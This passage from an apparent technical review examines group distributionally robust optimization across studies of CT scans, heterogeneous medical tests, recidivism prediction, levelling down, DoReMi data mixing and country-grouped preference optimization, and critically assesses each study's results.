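The groups were far more imbalanced in a study of lung scans by Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*. Their network classifies each scan as showing one of two lung cancers (adenocarcinoma or squamous cell cancer), COVID-19 or healthy lungs. Combining these four classes with sex gives eight groups. Of the 734 training scans, 125 show women with adenocarcinoma, but only five show women with squamous cell cancer.

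With so few examples, group DRO might put nearly all its weight on one group. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty of strength α on unequal group weights. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Training method | F1, women with squamous cancer | Average F1 over classes and sexes |
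|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| Focal loss | 0.46 | 0.777 |
| Group DRO, α = 0 | 0.53 | 0.804 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.759 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.787 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.815 |
| Group DRO, α = 1 | 0.32 | 0.787 |

Johnny and colleagues conclude that a penalty of 0.5 best balances protecting the worst group with keeping average performance stable. However, the penalty in their formulas can't affect the training updates. It depends only on the group weights, so it has no gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and the rule for updating the group weights leaves it out. If the code follows the formulas, the five group DRO rows should differ only by chance and by any effect the penalty had on when training stopped. The average F1 of these five rows on women with squamous cancer is 0.44, slightly below that of focal loss.

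The irregular results also suggest chance variation. The F1 scores with α = 0 and α = 0.5 could come from as few as five and seven correctly identified scans, so two patients could account for the difference. The researchers also chose the best α using the same 155 validation scans as the reported results.

To work, a penalty would have to restrain the adversary that sets the weights. Subtracting α times the relative entropy from the adversary's objective, as in the derivation of the tilted loss, gives a group tilt of t = 1/α, with every group counted equally, so a penalty of α = 0.5 would correspond to t = 2.

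The algorithm also handles very small groups poorly, because it treats a group that is missing from a batch as having a loss of zero, which lowers that group's weight relative to the others. If the batches of eight scans are random, about 95% contain no woman with squamous cancer. The original group DRO algorithm avoids this by drawing from every group equally often.

A second task was to detect COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals. Group DRO without the penalty scored 0.817, focal loss 0.827, and the best penalised version 0.835. At one hospital, all the methods had an average F1 over the two classes of just under 0.5. That hospital's validation data contained no COVID-19 scans, so the F1 score for COVID-19 was zero whatever the model did, and the average could not exceed 0.5. Johnny and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to a difference in scanners or procedures.

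### Patients who had different tests

Some groups have a high loss because their data contain less information. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) studied patients grouped by which medical tests they had received. A patient with only a questionnaire is usually harder to diagnose than one who also has blood results. Group DRO can give more weight to the first patient's group even when no model could do better on it.

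Their objective compares each group with its own lowest achievable loss, L*_g:

min over models of [ max over g of ( L_g − L*_g ) ]

Suppose one group has a loss of 0.35 and could reach 0.32, while another has a loss of 0.33 and could reach 0.25. Group DRO gives more weight to the first group because its loss is higher, while the new objective gives more weight to the second because its loss can fall by 0.08 instead of 0.03. Oren and colleagues used a similar correction for topics that are hard for any language model.

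The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on each group and measuring their loss on held-out patients. They subtract a margin for uncertainty, so that an estimate that is too high is less likely to hide a group's need for improvement. When a group has few patients, the margin can remove most of the correction. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027.

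The study directly compares ordinary group DRO with ERM, using only the features that all the groups share. On the task of predicting cardiovascular disease in a survey of 17,005 American adults, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%. In data on 920 heart patients from four hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.9%. Konti and colleagues did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

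For the heart patients, using more of the tests raised worst-group accuracy much more than changing the objective did. Separate models that used all of each hospital's features reached 74.8% on the worst group, and the new method reached 74.4% with one shared model. On the survey data, the new method scored 65.7%, slightly below ordinary group DRO, probably because the shared features already contained most of the useful information. When the researchers gave each survey group entirely different features, the new method reached 64.5%, compared with 62.8% for the best competing method and 56.0% for separate models.

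A method can have a lower loss than its competitors without having higher accuracy. On 128,680 records of breast exams, the new method had a worst-group loss of 1.05, while three competing methods had losses between 2.4 and 3.7. But its worst-group accuracy was 62.2%, and two of the three did better, with the best at 64.5%. The competitors' high losses mean that they often gave wrong answers high probabilities, which matters if doctors rely on those probabilities. Konti and colleagues found that subtracting the achievable loss helps when that loss differs between groups and can be estimated reliably.

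### Predicting who will reoffend

Outcomes that are hard to predict also cause problems when training has no group labels. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) trained linear classifiers on the COMPAS dataset to predict whether a person will commit another crime after release. They split the test data by each of seven yes-or-no attributes, such as being female or under a certain age, and measured the error on the worse side of each split. The attributes were among the model's inputs, but none of the training methods used them to form groups.

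One method minimised the CVaR, here the average loss over the 40% of examples with the highest losses. ERM's overall error was no more than about 37.5%. A misclassified example always has a higher logistic loss than a correctly classified one, so at the ERM solution the worst 40% would contain roughly all the people the model misclassified, plus a few others. Two people can have identical records when only one of them reoffends. No model could classify both correctly, yet CVaR training can put extra weight on whichever one the model got wrong.

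Duchi and colleagues restrict the adversary to choosing weights based on the features, not the outcome. It weights the expected loss E[ℓ | x] for each set of features x, so people with identical records receive the same weight. Few people have identical records in practice, so the method also requires the weights to change gradually between similar people. The engineer sets how quickly the weights may change. The method is ERM if they can't change at all and the unrestricted version if they can change without limit.

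The table gives the error on the worse side of each split, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The last two columns give the change from ERM in percentage points.

| Attribute | ERM | CVaR | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
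| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

CVaR training did worse than ERM on every split, though the difference for "young" was within the margin of error. Another unrestricted version, which squares the losses above a threshold, did even worse, raising the error by 4.0 to 10.9 points. The restricted version lowered the error by one to three points on six splits, but did slightly worse than ERM on the split with the highest error. The paper's text reports the largest improvement on the split between young and old, which doesn't match the published figures.

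These results support restricting the adversary, as *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also does, but the gains are small. The restricted method's basic guarantee assumes that people with the same features have the same risk in every group. Duchi and colleagues note that this may be false for reoffending, because unrecorded factors such as income and location can vary with race. They extend the method to cover such factors, but only if the factors' effect on the expected loss has a known limit.

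### Levelling down

A model can treat two groups more equally by becoming less accurate on the better-off one. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is often the way to satisfy a fairness measure with the least loss of accuracy, because most such measures don't specify how a model should achieve equality.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods for image classifiers on CelebA, including oversampling, penalties on unequal error rates and networks trained to hide the protected attribute. These methods narrowed the gaps between men and women by lowering accuracy for both groups, especially the one with higher accuracy.

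Their explanation is that once a large network fits all its training images, a penalty on the difference between the groups' training errors has nothing to correct. The remaining gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group. Anything that makes the network less accurate can narrow this gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has the same error rate for every group.

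Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the strength of three penalties on X-ray models and found that no group's overall performance improved at any strength. Penalties strong enough to make the groups' error rates equal also damaged the model badly.

Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, so leveling down, or making a better-off group worse, doesn't improve its objective. If two groups have losses of 0.5 and 0.2, raising the lower loss to 0.5 closes the gap but leaves the maximum unchanged. However, the objective also doesn't penalize an increase in a group's loss until that loss becomes the highest.

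When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods on CelebA, group DRO scored 41 points higher than ERM on the worst group (88.9% compared with 47.8%) and two points lower on average. The results on hospital records were less favourable, because group DRO over age bands made predictions worse for younger patients and barely helped anyone else. Training can therefore harm some groups without helping the worst-off, even though the objective does not reward this.

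Zietlow and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data and generates new training images for it. They did not test group DRO, which also targets the worst group. With four groups defined by sex and label, and about 160,000 training images, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, averaged over 32 labels.

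With 10,000 images and only two groups, men and women, the same method slightly improved both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worse-off group, but the equal-opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. An engineer who compared models by the gap alone would have rejected the more accurate one.

### Choosing the training text for a language model

Language-model researchers have used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, worked with The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, such as Wikipedia, legal documents and web pages. Their method has three steps:

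1. Train a small reference model on the usual mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using the sources as groups and subtracting the reference model's loss from the second model's loss.
3. Average the group weights over the second training run, and use them as the proportions of text for training a large model in the ordinary way.

The subtraction in the second step keeps the method from favouring text that is hard for any model to predict. Both small models had 280 million parameters, and the large one had 8 billion. The new mix lowered the large model's perplexity on all 22 sources and raised its average accuracy on five language tasks by 6.5 points. With the new mix, the large model took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy it had after 200,000 steps on the original mix. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one.

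The new mix raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of medical articles from PubMed Central from 10.7% to 0.5%, so it did not simply favour rare sources. Perplexity improved even on sources whose share fell. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because some kinds of text need few examples and the model can learn about them from other sources.

The large model never trains with group DRO. The study also compares the two ways of using the weights on models of equal size. The table gives the log-perplexity, the average cross-entropy per token, so lower is better.

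| Model | Average over sources | Worst source | Sources better than ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters, ERM | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| 280 million, group DRO | 2.27 | 2.33 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million, ordinary training on the new mix | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion parameters, ERM | 1.87 | 1.94 | – |
| 1 billion, group DRO | 2.02 | 2.11 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion, ordinary training on the new mix | 1.83 | 1.92 | 19 of 22 |

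At 1 billion parameters, group DRO did worse than ERM on every source, including the worst one. Training to minimize the worst group's loss can thus produce a higher loss than ERM on every group. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that group DRO multiplies the losses by weights instead of drawing more text from the sources with high weights. Ordinary training on the new mix, which changes how often each source appears, did much better.

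None of these results measure accuracy on a minority group, because the groups are sources of text and the five tasks measure average accuracy. The 2026 language-model test by Cao and colleagues also grouped text by source and reported only average accuracy.

### Learning from people in different countries

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies often train it further on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to this stage, dividing the people who state the preferences into groups. In their main experiment, the groups were five countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data were multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics and religion, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred response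 was the most common answer in that country, and the other was a randomly chosen alternative.

The loss compares the model's probabilities π with the probabilities π₀ that it gave before this training:

h = log[ π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ] − log[ π(other) / π₀(other) ]
loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The engineer chooses β. If β is 0.1, for example, the training target for h is 5, which would make the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's about 150 times what it was before training. The group version minimises the average loss of the country where that loss is highest. The prompt includes the country's name, so the model can learn different answers for different countries.

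Ramesh and colleagues compared this group version with ordinary training on the same loss, using Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Over five runs, the group version had a lower loss on the worst-off country and correctly ordered a larger share of that country's response pairs. They published these results only as graphs. Unlike the studies of text sources, this one measured accuracy on the worst-off group of people.

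But the worst-off groups were not the smallest. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, the two hardest were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most questions. The model had already done worse on both before the group weights had any effect. In simulations, importance weighting, which weights groups by size, made no difference when the groups were the same size but had different preferences, while group DRO still helped. Ramesh and colleagues found little benefit from group DRO when the groups were similar in both size and difficulty.

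The experiment also leaves out minorities within each country. If 55% of people in a country choose one answer and 45% choose another, only the first can be the preferred response. A model could score perfectly on all five countries and still never give the answer that nearly half of a country's people chose.
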